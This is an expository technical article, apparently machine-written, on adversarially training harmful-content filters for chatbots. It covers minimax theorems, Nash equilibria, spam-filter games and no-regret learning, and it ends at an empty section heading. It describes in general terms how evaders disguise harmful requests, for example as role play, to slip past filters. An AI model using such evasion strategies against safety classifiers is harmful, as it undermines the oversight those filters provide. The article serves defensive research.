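# Theoretical guarantees for adversarially trained content filters and the limits of game-theoretic safety training

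## What does it mean to train a content filter against an adversary?

A content filter, also known as a guardrail or a harmful-content classifier, is a model that classifies texts as harmful or harmless. Companies that run chatbots can use filters to check both users' prompts and the main language model's responses. Most filters learn from a fixed collection of labelled examples, but some learn in a contest against a second model that keeps producing texts the filter gets wrong. Several papers use game theory to prove mathematical guarantees about this contest. It is easy to read too much into these guarantees, because a proof that the contest has a stable end point does not show that the filter works well at that point.

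### What a filter does and how it fails

In the simplest formal model, a filter is a function that labels every text harmful or harmless. In practice, filters usually produce a score, and the operator chooses the threshold. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that reads a user's request, with or without the assistant's response, and returns 14 numbers between 0 and 1, one for each category of harm in its policy. By default it flags an item when any of the 14 reaches 0.5. Raising the threshold sends fewer harmless items to human reviewers but lets more harmful ones through. On a test set built by its developers, with the threshold set to flag at most 5% of safe items, the filter caught 78.6% of harmful requests and 93.2% of harmful responses. It did much better than the other open models in the comparison but still missed about a fifth of harmful requests.

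A filter can make two kinds of error: flagging a harmless text (a false positive) or passing a harmful one (a false negative, or miss). *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) illustrates false positives with a student who asks how not to "bomb" a test at school. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) measures the two errors separately, as the probability of a flag given that the text is benign and the probability of no flag given that it is harmful.

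A single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between flagging benign content and missing harmful content. On Hu's test items, about half of which are harmful, the language models Gemma-2-9B and gpt-4.1-mini have similar accuracy, at 82.7% and 84.7%. But Gemma flags 27.2% of the benign items and misses 7.5% of the harmful ones, while gpt-4.1-mini flags 5.7% and misses 24.9%. Other models are even more lopsided, with Llama-3.1-8B flagging 85% of benign content and OLMo-2-7B missing 54% of harmful content.

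Measuring either rate requires first deciding what counts as harmful. *GLiGuard* (2026), which presents another filter, traces a meaningful share of the filter's apparent mistakes to disputable labels. For example, a benchmark marks first-person accounts of self-harm as unsafe even though they contain no request. Among the genuine misses, the main weakness was harmful requests disguised as role play or elaborate fiction, and adversarial training is meant to address such disguises.

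### From a fixed dataset to an opponent

Ordinary training takes a fixed set of labelled texts and adjusts the filter's parameters until the average error on that set is small. Iris Content Guard learned this way, from about 60,000 records that a jury of language models had labelled and another 107,000 with softer labels from a larger model. Write $\theta$ for the filter's parameters, $(x, y)$ for a text and its correct label, $D$ for the source of the examples, and $L$ for the loss, a number that grows as the filter's answer departs from the label. The goal is then

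$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\,L(\theta, x, y)\,].$$

The average covers only the texts in the collection, so if few of them are disguised, a filter can do badly on disguised texts and still score well.

Adversarial training puts the worst case where the average case was. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set out the idea for image classifiers:

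$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

Here $\delta$ is a small change to the picture and $S$ is the set of changes open to the attacker. The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the permitted change to each picture that most increases the current classifier's loss. The outer minimisation is the training, which looks for parameters that keep the loss low even after that change. A training goal in which one player minimises the quantity that the other maximises is called a minimax objective. If the loss comes close to zero, no permitted change fools the classifier. This guarantee covers only the changes in $S$, and it does not ensure that training can find such parameters. Under strong attack, the networks that Mądry and colleagues trained kept more than 89% accuracy on handwritten digits but only 46% on a standard set of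 small colour photographs.

Text has no natural counterpart to a slight change of pixels, since a rewrite can alter every word and leave the harmful request intact. So the attack needs a writer. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*, train a filter named DuoGuard against a generator, a language model that takes a labelled text and writes a new version $\tilde{x}$ with the same label. Their objective is

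$$\min_{p_\theta}\,\max_{p_\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}\sim p_\phi}\,[-\log p_\theta(y\mid \tilde{x})]\;-\;\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\phi \,\|\, p_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The term $p_\theta(y\mid\tilde{x})$ is the probability that the filter assigns to the correct label, so the bracket is large when the filter is confidently wrong. The filter is trained to lower the bracket and the generator to raise it. The last term penalizes the generator for departing from its reference model $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the model from which its training started; $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. A large $\beta$ keeps the generator's texts close to what the reference model would produce.

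People can also act as the adversary. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, built a filter to reject story continuations in which a character gets hurt, then attacked it in three rounds. Contractors first wrote deceptive examples by hand, then the language model GPT-3 paraphrased those examples, and finally contractors made more with a tool that suggested word substitutions. After each round, the researchers trained a new filter with the latest examples added to its training data. On ordinary test texts, at a threshold strict enough to reject about a quarter of harmless continuations, the filter missed 2 of 2,447 injurious items both before and after this training. The improvement appeared only when contractors attacked the filter. Those using the tool still found texts that fooled it, but the average time they needed doubled from 13 minutes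 to 26.

### The vocabulary of games

Proofs about this kind of training treat the two sides as players in a game. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so a single number, the payoff, describes each outcome. A player can use a pure strategy, which is one fixed action, or a mixed strategy, which picks an action at random with chosen probabilities. A filter with fixed parameters and a fixed threshold is a pure strategy because it always gives the same text the same verdict. An operator who keeps two filters and picks one at random for each incoming text uses a mixed strategy.

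A best response is the strategy that does best against a fixed opponent. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, so that neither player gains by changing alone. Karlin and Peres (2015), in *Game Theory, Alive*, state the central result, John von Neumann's minimax theorem, for any zero-sum game in which each player has finitely many actions:

$$\max_{x}\min_{y}\, x^{T}\!A\,y \;=\; V \;=\; \min_{y}\max_{x}\, x^{T}\!A\,y.$$

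In this formula, $A$ is the table of payoffs, $x$ and $y$ are now the two players' mixed strategies, and $V$ is the value of the game. The player who wants a high payoff can secure an average of at least $V$ whatever the opponent does, and the opponent can keep that average from exceeding $V$.

### A small game between a filter and an evader

Suppose an operator has two filters, and an evader, who wants harmful texts to pass, has two ways of writing them. The invented figures below give the share of harmful texts caught, which the operator wants to be high and the evader wants to be low.

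| | Plain wording | Disguised wording |
|---|---|---|
| Filter tuned to plain wording | 90% | 30% |
| Filter tuned to disguised wording | 50% | 80% |

An operator who relies on a fixed dataset will choose the wrong filter here. If nine in ten of the harmful texts in the dataset use plain wording, the plain-wording filter catches 84% of them and the other filter catches 53%, so the operator chooses the plain-wording filter. The evader then disguises every harmful text, and the catch rate falls to 30%.

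The game has no pure equilibrium, because in every cell of the table one player would prefer to switch strategies. If the operator uses the plain-wording filter, the evader prefers disguise. If the evader uses disguise, the operator prefers the filter tuned to it. The evader then goes back to plain wording, and the operator goes back to the plain-wording filter.

The operator can solve this by choosing between the two filters at random, using the plain-wording filter with probability $p$. The operator then catches $90p + 50(1-p) = 50 + 40p$ per cent of plain texts and $30p + 80(1-p) = 80 - 50p$ per cent of disguised texts. If the two rates differ, the evader picks the kind of text with the lower one, so the operator does best to make them equal. That gives $90p = 30$, or $p = 1/3$, so the operator uses the plain-wording filter a third of the time and the other filter two thirds of the time,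 and catches 63.3 per cent of each kind of text.

Likewise, if the evader uses plain wording with probability $q$, the plain-wording filter catches $30 + 60q$ per cent and the other filter catches $80 - 30q$ per cent. These are equal at $q = 5/9$, so the evader writes plainly five times in nine and disguises the rest. The catch rate is again 63.3%, which is the value of the game. Neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, because every option gives the same result against the other's mixture. Randomising helps the operator, who could otherwise guarantee only 50%, by always using the filter tuned to disguise. An even split between the filters would guarantee 55%.

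Still, more than a third of the harmful texts get through at equilibrium, when both sides play optimally, because the operator's two filters are mediocre. Only a better filter would lower that share, and using one would change the game being played.

The table also leaves out false positives. A third filter that flagged every text would have a 100% catch rate but make the service useless. A realistic payoff therefore has to penalise false alarms, as in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* by Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016). In their model, the evader earns a reward from an attack and incurs a penalty when caught, and the operator incurs a further loss for flagging normal users. Randomising is still necessary. In most cases of interest they find no pure equilibrium, because each player can exploit a fixed choice by the other.

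### Four claims behind the word "guarantee"

Researchers can try to prove that adversarial training has an equilibrium, that training reaches it, that the equilibrium is safe, or that its safety carries over to real use. Each claim needs its own assumptions, and proving one does not prove the others.

The existence of an equilibrium tends to be the easiest guarantee to prove. In the small game, it requires only a finite table and players who can randomise. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) studies a different pair of players, an attacker that writes prompts and a defender, the language model that answers them. It proves that this game has a unique Nash equilibrium in the tabular setting, an idealisation in which a player can set its behaviour separately for every possible text. Real networks use the same parameters for all texts, so correcting one answer disturbs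 others. The survey *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the classical conditions for swapping the minimum and the maximum, and for global convergence, do not hold for generative adversarial networks, an older contest between two neural networks.

Whether the players converge to an equilibrium depends on how they update their strategies. The small game has an equilibrium, but if the two players take turns playing a best response to the other's last move, they cycle through the four cells forever. A convergence theorem therefore has to specify an update rule and show why it settles. Deng and colleagues state existence and convergence in a single theorem, and the convergence part requires a suitable choice of $\beta$.

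Deng and colleagues conclude that at equilibrium the filter does its best to detect harmful inputs. That may well be true, but it guarantees little, as the 63.3% figure shows. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, prove a stronger result about a defender. If play converges to a Nash equilibrium, the defender's response to every prompt is safe. This result needs the additional assumption that the defender can always refuse and that a refusal scores zero, while harmful responses score below zero. "Safe" here means safe according to the judge, the model that scores the responses, and Liu and colleagues accept that an exact equilibrium is hard to reach in practice. *MAGIC* (2026) likewise assumes that every prompt has a safe fallback reply. A filter has no equally easy fallback, because its nearest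 equivalent to refusing everything is flagging everything, which would hurt harmless users.

Operators care whether a filter's training results hold in use. If the evader in the small game gains a third way of writing that each filter catches only 20% of the time, it switches to it at once and the value drops from 63.3% to 20%, though the original calculation was correct for the original table. Outside training, a filter may face an adaptive attacker, someone who sees how the finished defence behaves, adjusts to it, and isn't limited to the kinds of attack the generator writes. Mądry and colleagues explicitly included the permitted attacks in their objective, as the set $S$. The DuoGuard objective has no such set, so in practice it covers whichever attacks the generator, held near its reference model by $\beta$, happens to write.

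## When does the contest between a filter and an evader have an equilibrium?

The small game had two filters and two ways of writing, so von Neumann's theorem for finite tables guarantees an equilibrium. A real filter can have millions of adjustable weights, and an evader can choose from more texts than anyone could list. Whether an equilibrium still exists depends on what each player may choose and how the payoff changes with those choices.

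### The minimax theorem and its conditions

A more general version of von Neumann's theorem allows infinitely many strategies. Suppose the operator picks a strategy $u$ from a set $U$ to keep a payoff $J(u,a)$ low, for example the filter's average loss, while the evader picks $a$ from a set $\mathcal{A}$ to push it up. If $U$ and $\mathcal{A}$ are compact and convex, and $J$ is continuous, convex in $u$ and concave in $a$, then

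$$\min_{u\in U}\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}} J(u,a)\;=\;\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\min_{u\in U} J(u,a),$$

and some pair $(u^*,a^*)$ achieves this common value. That pair is a Nash equilibrium. On the left-hand side the operator commits first and the evader replies, and on the right-hand side the evader commits first. Replying is an advantage, so in any game the left-hand side is at least as large as the right. When the two are equal, neither player gains from seeing the other's strategy in advance.

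A set is compact, roughly, if it is bounded and includes its edges. Here, bounded means that there is a limit on the size of the filter's weights and on how far the evader may alter a text. Without compactness, a player might keep improving and never reach a best strategy. A set is convex if every blend of two permitted strategies is also permitted. The weights of a simple linear filter meet this condition, since averaging two lists of weights gives another list of weights. Texts do not, because two emails cannot be averaged to produce a third.

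Continuity means that a small change in strategy makes only a small change in the payoff. A hard verdict breaks this condition because a tiny change in a text's score can move it across the threshold. Convexity for the operator means that a blend of two filters loses no more than the two do on average, and concavity for the evader means that a blend of two attacks does at least as much damage as the two do on average.

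One standard proof that an equilibrium exists uses best responses. Compactness and continuity ensure that each player has a best response to anything the other does. Convexity and concavity ensure that any blend of a player's best responses to a given strategy is also a best response. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then gives a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other. Without convexity and concavity, a player's best response can jump from one strategy to a distant one when the opponent shifts slightly, and such a pair may not exist.

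A player who chooses probabilities instead of a single strategy chooses from a convex set, because the average of two probability distributions is also a probability distribution. The expected payoff is linear in each player's probabilities, so it is both convex and concave in them. This is why every finite game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies.

### Why one fixed filter may not be enough

*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) gives an example that readers can check by hand. In filter terms, each text is a point on a line. Half the texts are harmless and sit at 0. The other half are harmful and split evenly between −1 and 1. The attacker may move any text, harmless or harmful, by up to 1. The operator has two filters, one that flags everything left of −1/2 and another that flags everything right of 1/2.

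With no attacker, each filter gets a quarter of the texts wrong, because it misses the harmful ones on the side it ignores. Under attack, each filter gets every text wrong, because the attacker moves the harmful texts to 0, where both filters pass them, and the harmless texts to the side that the filter flags. If the operator flips a coin to choose between the filters, the attacker has to guess which side will be flagged, and the error rate falls from 100% to 75%. If the attacker always moved the harmless texts to the right, the operator could cut the error rate to 50% by using only the left-hand filter. So the attacker flips a coin as well, and then neither the operator nor the attacker can gain by changing strategy.

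This equilibrium depends on the operator having only these two filters to choose from. A filter that passes every text gets exactly half of them wrong, whatever the attacker does, which is a lower error rate than the equilibrium mixture achieves. Adding it to the operator's options lowers the value of the game to 50%. The value can't go lower, because an attacker can make the two classes indistinguishable by moving every text to 0.

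A fixed filter can still come with a guarantee when there is no equilibrium. Adversarial training tries to find the single filter with the lowest worst-case loss. Meunier and colleagues show that allowing mixtures, where the operator picks a filter at random for each text, can only lower that loss and makes no difference when there is no attacker. The attacker may know the odds of each filter being picked, but the mixture helps only if the attacker doesn't know which filter will read the next text.

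### Equilibria for spam filters

Researchers first worked out these questions for email spam. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes a game between a classifier and a spammer. The classifier chooses which features to measure and a rule for labelling every possible email. The spammer chooses a rule that modifies each spam email and leaves legitimate mail unchanged. The classifier gains utility for each right label and loses utility for each wrong label and each feature it measures. The spammer gains utility for each spam email that gets through and loses utility for each edit. The game is not zero-sum, because the classifier does not gain the utility that the spammer loses by editing.

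Dalvi and colleagues' existence theorem covers a restricted case, in which changing one email into another either costs the spammer one unit or is impossible. Such a game always has a Nash equilibrium, and an algorithm can find it in time polynomial in the number of emails. They omitted the proof for lack of space and left the general case open. If emails have a finite number of features, each with finitely many values, a mixed equilibrium must exist because every finite game has one, but computing it is difficult. Ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 distinct emails and $2^{1024}$ ways of labelling them, and a real spam filter uses thousands of features.

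So they computed best responses instead. The spammer made the smallest edits that would fool an ordinary filter, and a second filter was designed to counter exactly those edits. In a test on 2,412 legitimate emails and 481 spam emails, the ordinary filter missed 94 of the unedited spam emails. Once the spammer could add up to 20 words to each, it missed all 481. The filter designed for the additions missed 93 and flagged no legitimate mail. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the one designed for that edit missed 164. These gains are large, but they were measured against a single move that the filter was correctly designed to counter. In a longer contest, where the two sides kept responding to each other, the filter's results swung between two levels and never settled.

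Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, changed the game so that an equilibrium exists without any randomising. The filter's strategy is a list of weights $w$, and it scores an email $x$ by the weighted sum $w^{T}x$. The sender's strategy is a transformed version $\dot{x}_i$ of each training email $x_i$. In the version based on logistic regression, a standard method for fitting linear classifiers, and with all $n$ emails equally important, the two sides try to minimise the following costs:

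$$\text{filter:}\quad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(w^{T}\dot{x}_i,\,y_i)+\frac{\rho_f}{2}\|w\|^2,$$

$$\text{sender:}\quad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(w^{T}\dot{x}_i,\,-1)+\frac{\rho_s}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|\dot{x}_i-x_i\|^2.$$

Here $y_i$ is $+1$ for spam and $-1$ for legitimate mail, and $\ell(z,y)=\log(1+e^{-yz})$ is a smooth penalty for giving an email a score with the wrong sign. The sender is a single player representing all senders, including honest ones, so it wants every email to get a low score. $\rho_f$ sets the strength of the penalty on large weights, and $\rho_s$ sets the strength of the penalty on changing an email.

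Both costs are continuous, each is convex in that player's own choice, and both players choose from compact convex sets. By a standard theorem, any game with these properties, zero-sum or not, has at least one equilibrium in pure strategies. These properties can hold because the model replaces the hard verdict with the smooth penalty $\ell$ and represents emails as continuous vectors instead of lists of words. The sender in the model can therefore put, for example, 0.4 of a word into an email. Brückner and colleagues accept that this extra freedom for the sender would typically make the filter more defensive than it needs to be.

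They were more interested in whether the equilibrium is unique. This hardly matters in a zero-sum game, because all equilibria have the same value and a player can use a strategy from any of them. In other games, two players who choose strategies from different equilibria can both do arbitrarily badly. The equilibrium is unique if the two penalty functions have the same curvature and the penalties $\rho_f$ and $\rho_s$ are strong enough. For the cost functions above, $\rho_f\,\rho_s\ge 1$ suffices. To meet this condition when the sender's penalty for changing emails is weak, the filter needs a strong penalty on large weights.

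The argument puts both players' choices into one list $z=(w,\dot{x})$ and their gradients, the slopes of their costs in their own choices, into one vector $g(z)$. At an equilibrium $z^*$ no permitted move lowers a player's cost, so $g(z^*)^{T}(z-z^*)\ge 0$ for every permitted $z$. If $z'$ were a second equilibrium, the same would hold with the two exchanged, and adding the two inequalities would give

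$$\big(g(z^*)-g(z')\big)^{T}(z^*-z')\le 0.$$

The conditions on curvature and penalties make this product strictly positive for any two different points, so a second equilibrium is impossible. Kanzow found an error in an earlier proof of uniqueness, in *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2009). The proof relied on the sum of two matrices having a property because each matrix has it, which does not follow in general.

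Brückner and colleagues tested filters on four email collections of 75,496 to 169,612 messages each. They measured performance by the F-measure, which combines the share of flagged emails that are spam with the share of spam that the filter flags, and is 1 for a perfect filter. On mail from an email service provider, ordinary logistic regression scored 0.957 when the sender changed nothing and 0.912 when the sender played the equilibrium strategy. The equilibrium filter was steadier, scoring 0.924 and 0.925 in the same two conditions. That was 0.033 lower than logistic regression against the passive sender and only 0.013 higher against the active one.

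A harder test used real mail in chronological order, from senders who had not been set up to play an equilibrium. Across the four collections, the equilibrium version of logistic regression did significantly better than the ordinary version in 59 comparisons and significantly worse in 5. It also beat a filter built for the worst case, by 57 comparisons to 5. It had no significant advantage over ordinary methods on the collection that spanned only a few months, presumably because senders had little time to change. The advantage shrank as the training set grew, and finding the equilibrium took up to 150 times as long as ordinary training.

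This is good evidence that planning for an adaptive sender can help, even if real spammers don't follow the model. It is weaker evidence for the equilibrium itself, because the equilibrium depends on the sender's cost of change, $\rho_s$. Brückner and colleagues tried to estimate $\rho_s$ from the most recent training mail, but it had almost no effect on performance there. They could not estimate it that way, so they fixed it at a value that generally worked well.

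### Filters that mix thresholds

Dritsoula and colleagues keep the hard verdict, and randomising returns with it. In their model the attacker chooses one attack $v$ from a finite list, and the defender may use any classifier $c$ that labels every item on the list. Write $R(v)$ for the attacker's reward, $c_d$ for the penalty when caught and $c_{fa}$ for the defender's cost of a false alarm. A given user is an attacker with probability $p$. Otherwise the user is an ordinary one who produces item $v$ with probability $P_N(v)$. The payoffs, which both players want to be high, are

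$$U^A(v,c)=R(v)-c_d\,\mathbf{1}[c\text{ flags }v],$$

$$U^D(v,c)=-U^A(v,c)-F(c),$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The term $F(c)$ is the expected cost of false alarms for each attacker. It equals $c_{fa}$ times the chance that $c$ flags an ordinary user, times $(1-p)/p$, the number of ordinary users per attacker.

False alarms hurt the defender without helping the attacker, so this game is not zero-sum. But the false-alarm term depends only on the defender's choice of classifier, so adding it to the attacker's payoff shifts the payoffs of all attacks by the same amount and does not change the attacker's best response. The new game is zero-sum and has the same equilibria, so the minimax theorem applies and linear programming can solve it.

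The defender also needs only threshold classifiers, which flag every item whose reward to the attacker is at least some level $t$. For any equilibrium, there is another with the same payoffs in which the defender uses only these classifiers. With 100 possible attacks, this cuts the number of classifiers from $2^{100}$ to 101. The result holds because the defender's mixture of classifiers affects the payoffs only through the probability of flagging each item. At equilibrium, this probability never falls as the reward rises, except possibly for items that ordinary users never produce, and a mixture of thresholds can reproduce any such pattern.

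The probabilities come from making each player indifferent. If the attacker is willing to use two attacks with neighbouring rewards $r_{i-1}$ and $r_i$, both must pay the same after the expected cost of detection. The higher one must therefore have a detection probability that is larger by $(r_i-r_{i-1})/c_d$, and that difference is the probability of using the threshold $r_i$. Likewise, if the defender flags item $v$ only some of the time, the benefit of catching an attacker there must equal the cost of false alarms, which gives

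$$\alpha_v=\frac{1-p}{p}\,\frac{c_{fa}}{c_d}\,P_N(v)$$

for the attacker's probability $\alpha_v$ of using $v$. So the attacker imitates ordinary users, but only on the more rewarding part of the list.

These formulas assume the attacker keeps the reward even when caught. Dritsoula and colleagues consider this reasonable for fake news or malicious apps, which do their harm before anyone removes them, but not for spam that a filter blocks before the user sees it. The assumption also doesn't fit a chatbot filter that blocks a harmful request before the chatbot answers. It fits better when a filter reviews conversations afterwards and closes accounts. The formulas also require the defender to know how much each attack is worth to the attacker, which is hard to estimate for harmful text.

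Their equilibrium filter is random and that of Brückner and colleagues is fixed, but the two results are compatible. A fixed filter needs convexity, which a smooth penalty on a linear score provides. With a hard verdict, the operator has to get the convexity by randomising.

### Learned attackers and neural classifiers

Later work replaced hand-specified edits with an attacker that learns, mostly for images. In the game of Bose, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Example Games*, the attacker is a generator $g$ that takes an item $x$, its label $y$ and some random noise $\eta$, and returns an altered item no further than $\varepsilon$ from the original. The classifier $f$ comes from a given class $\mathcal{F}$. The game is zero-sum, with payoff

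$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(f(g(x,y,\eta)),\,y\big)\big],$$

the classifier's average loss on the altered items. If the loss, the distance and the class $\mathcal{F}$ are all convex, and the generator can be any measurable function that respects the limit $\varepsilon$, then the minimum and the maximum change places and the game has an equilibrium.

The key step in the proof is to replace the generator with the distribution $p_g$ of altered items it produces, since the classifier's loss depends only on that distribution. The average loss is linear in $p_g$, and the set of distributions within the limit is compact and convex. Ky Fan's minimax theorem, another generalisation of von Neumann's, then applies. The classifier does not need to randomise because $\mathcal{F}$ is convex, so it can choose any blend of the functions in $\mathcal{F}$, and the loss is convex in its output. Bose and colleagues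 name two main cases in which $\mathcal{F}$ is convex: when it contains every measurable function, and when it contains linear classifiers on fixed features.

Meunier and colleagues object to relying on convex losses. Operators care about the number of mistakes, and earlier proofs show that no convex loss is a reliable substitute for that number when an attacker is present. A classifier at equilibrium for a convex loss may therefore not be at equilibrium for the number of mistakes.

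Their own theorem avoids the problem by letting both players randomise. The operator chooses a probability distribution $\mu$ over classifier parameters $\theta$. The attacker chooses a distribution $Q$ of altered items from the set $\mathcal{A}_\varepsilon$, which contains every distribution that the attacker can reach by moving each item at most $\varepsilon$ and keeping its label. Then

$$\inf_{\mu}\,\max_{Q\in\mathcal{A}_\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\mu,\,(x,y)\sim Q}[\ell(\theta,(x,y))]\;=\;\max_{Q\in\mathcal{A}_\varepsilon}\,\inf_{\mu}\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\mu,\,(x,y)\sim Q}[\ell(\theta,(x,y))].$$

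The loss must be bounded and satisfy a one-sided form of continuity in the item, but it need not be convex. A loss that scores each verdict as right or wrong meets the continuity condition for ordinary neural networks. The formula uses $\inf$ instead of a minimum because the operator may be able to approach the best possible worst-case loss without reaching it. The theorem therefore guarantees approximate equilibria, in which the operator's worst-case loss is arbitrarily close to that value. An exact equilibrium exists if the operator mixes a finite number of classifiers, or if the parameter set is compact and the loss is suitably continuous in the parameters.

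This is the most general of these existence results, and it covers neural networks. For text, compactness is easy to establish because there are only finitely many texts up to a given length. Applying the result also requires defining which rewrites the attacker may use, which is harder because no simple distance measure distinguishes a reworded harmful request from a different request.

Meunier and colleagues also trained mixtures of up to four networks on small colour photographs. Under attack, the mixtures were a little over one percentage point more accurate than a single adversarially trained network. Training took about four times as long with two networks and about twelve times as long with four. They caution that the experiments required too much computation to support precise conclusions.

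Another approach is to make the game finite again. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) restricts the game to a fixed set of known attacks and defences, so linear programming can solve it in polynomial time. The solution is optimal only against the attacks in that set. *When Should You Defend Your Classifier* (2021) studies an operator who chooses between countermeasures and an adversary who chooses whether to attack. It derives conditions for a unique equilibrium in which both sides randomise. This equilibrium exists only if the operator can mix countermeasures so that the attack's success rate leaves the adversary indifferent about attacking.

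### Distributions and weights

The theorems for learned attackers treat the players' choices as distributions or functions. But training adjusts the weights of one filter and one generator, and the problem is no longer convex when expressed in terms of those weights.

A tiny network shows why. Take the earlier points on a line, with harmless texts at 0 and harmful ones at −1 and 1, and no attacker. Let the filter flag a text when

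$$\max(0,w_1x)+\max(0,w_2x)-\tfrac12>0.$$

The filter classifies every text correctly with the weights $(w_1,w_2)=(1,-1)$, and also with $(-1,1)$, which swaps the roles of the two halves of the network. The average of these settings is $(0,0)$, which gives every text a score of $-\tfrac12$, so the filter misses every harmful text. A convex loss would be no higher at the average than at the two original settings, so the loss is not convex in the weights. An operator who instead flips a coin to choose between the two original filters still makes no mistakes.

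The same thing happens on the generator's side. The filter's expected loss is linear in the distribution of texts that the generator writes, but that distribution is not linear in the generator's weights. Averaging the weights of two generators does not give one that writes half its texts like the first and half like the second, and the averaged generator may write nonsense.

Bose and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks with a fixed architecture do not satisfy the assumptions of their theorem. They argue that such networks can still come close to the equilibrium, because large enough networks can approximate almost any function and the set of functions they represent is "almost convex". Earlier work in a related setting proved an approximate minimax result for certain architectures. This makes it plausible that large networks have an approximate equilibrium, but the size of the gap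 depends on the architecture, and whether gradient-based training finds it is a separate problem. For a single filter and a single generator with weights as the variables, the left-hand side of the minimax equation can be strictly larger than the right, in which case no pair of weight settings is a Nash equilibrium.

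## Does alternating training reach the equilibrium?

Adversarial training usually alternates between the two sides. The filter trains on the attacker's latest texts, and then the attacker starts again. If both sides always find their best response and the process settles, it has reached an equilibrium. But it may never settle, even if the game has an equilibrium.

### Best responses in the small game

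As the first section showed, alternating best responses in the game with two filters and two ways of writing cycle through the four cells of the table forever. The catch rate rises from 30% to 80% when the operator responds and falls to 50% when the evader does, then rises to 90% and falls back to 30% on their next turns. The spam contest run by Dalvi and colleagues swung between two levels in much the same way.

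The operator can't fix this by stopping just after its own move, when the catch rate is high, because the evader's next move cuts the rate from 80% to 50% or from 90% to 30%. A filter tested only against the attack it has just trained on will therefore look better than it is. Averaging over the cycle doesn't give the equilibrium either. The operator uses each filter half the time, and an even split guarantees a catch rate of only 55%, compared with 63.3% for the equilibrium mixture.

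### Averaging over gradual updates

Players can approach the equilibrium on average if they change their strategies gradually and take the whole history into account. One standard method is multiplicative weights. The operator gives each of its $n$ filters a weight, initially 1, and picks a filter with probability proportional to its weight. Let $u_t(i)$ be the share of round $t$'s harmful texts that filter $i$ catches, or would have caught if the operator had used it. After round $t$, the operator multiplies each filter $i$'s weight by $e^{\eta u_t(i)}$, where $\eta$ is a small step size.

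The operator's regret is the extra amount that the best single filter would have caught over all $T$ rounds. If $p_t$ is the list of probabilities in round $t$, the regret is

$$R_T=\max_i\sum_{t=1}^{T}u_t(i)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}p_t\cdot u_t.$$

To bound it, follow the sum of the weights. The sum starts at $n$, and by a standard inequality (Hoeffding's lemma) round $t$ multiplies it by at most $e^{\eta\,p_t\cdot u_t+\eta^2/8}$. At the end it is at least as large as the weight of the best filter alone. Comparing the two and taking logarithms gives

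$$R_T\le\frac{\ln n}{\eta}+\frac{\eta T}{8},\qquad\text{so}\qquad\frac{R_T}{T}\le\sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{2T}}\quad\text{when}\quad\eta=\sqrt{\frac{8\ln n}{T}}.$$

The average regret therefore shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{\log n/T}$, whatever the evader does. A method whose average regret goes to zero is called a no-regret method.

Now suppose that the evader also uses a no-regret method, to push the catch rate down. Let $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ be the averages of the operator's and the evader's mixtures over all rounds, $\bar{c}$ the average catch rate, and $r_o$ and $r_e$ the two average regrets. Against $\bar{y}$, no filter would have caught more than $\bar{c}+r_o$. Against $\bar{x}$, no way of writing would have brought the catch rate below $\bar{c}-r_e$. With $A$ as the table of catch rates, this means

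$$\min_y \bar{x}^{T}\!A\,y\;\ge\;\bar{c}-r_e\;\ge\;\max_x x^{T}\!A\,\bar{y}-r_o-r_e\;\ge\;V-r_o-r_e.$$

The operator's average mixture thus guarantees the value of the game minus the two regrets. In the small game, 100 rounds guarantee a catch rate of 51.6%, and 10,000 rounds guarantee 62.2%. Cutting the error by a factor of ten takes a hundred times as many rounds.

This guarantee requires each player to work out, after every round, how all of its strategies would have done, including those it didn't use. The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of $n$, but the work in each round grows with $n$ itself. A filter with 1,000 on-off settings has $2^{1000}$ versions. The natural logarithm of that is only about 693, but nobody can update $2^{1000}$ weights. An evader that plays a best response to the operator's current mixture in every round has no regret, so in that case only the operator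 needs to update gradually.

The operator must also deploy the average, by keeping the filters from many rounds and picking one at random for each text. If the payoff is a loss that is convex in the filter's score, averaging the saved filters' scores works at least as well. Averaging their weights may not work, as the tiny network in the previous section showed. The latest mixture is no substitute for the average. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2018 proof by Mertikopoulos and colleagues that the players' strategies keep cycling when both use certain no-regret methods, including multiplicative weights.

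### A linear classifier that never settles

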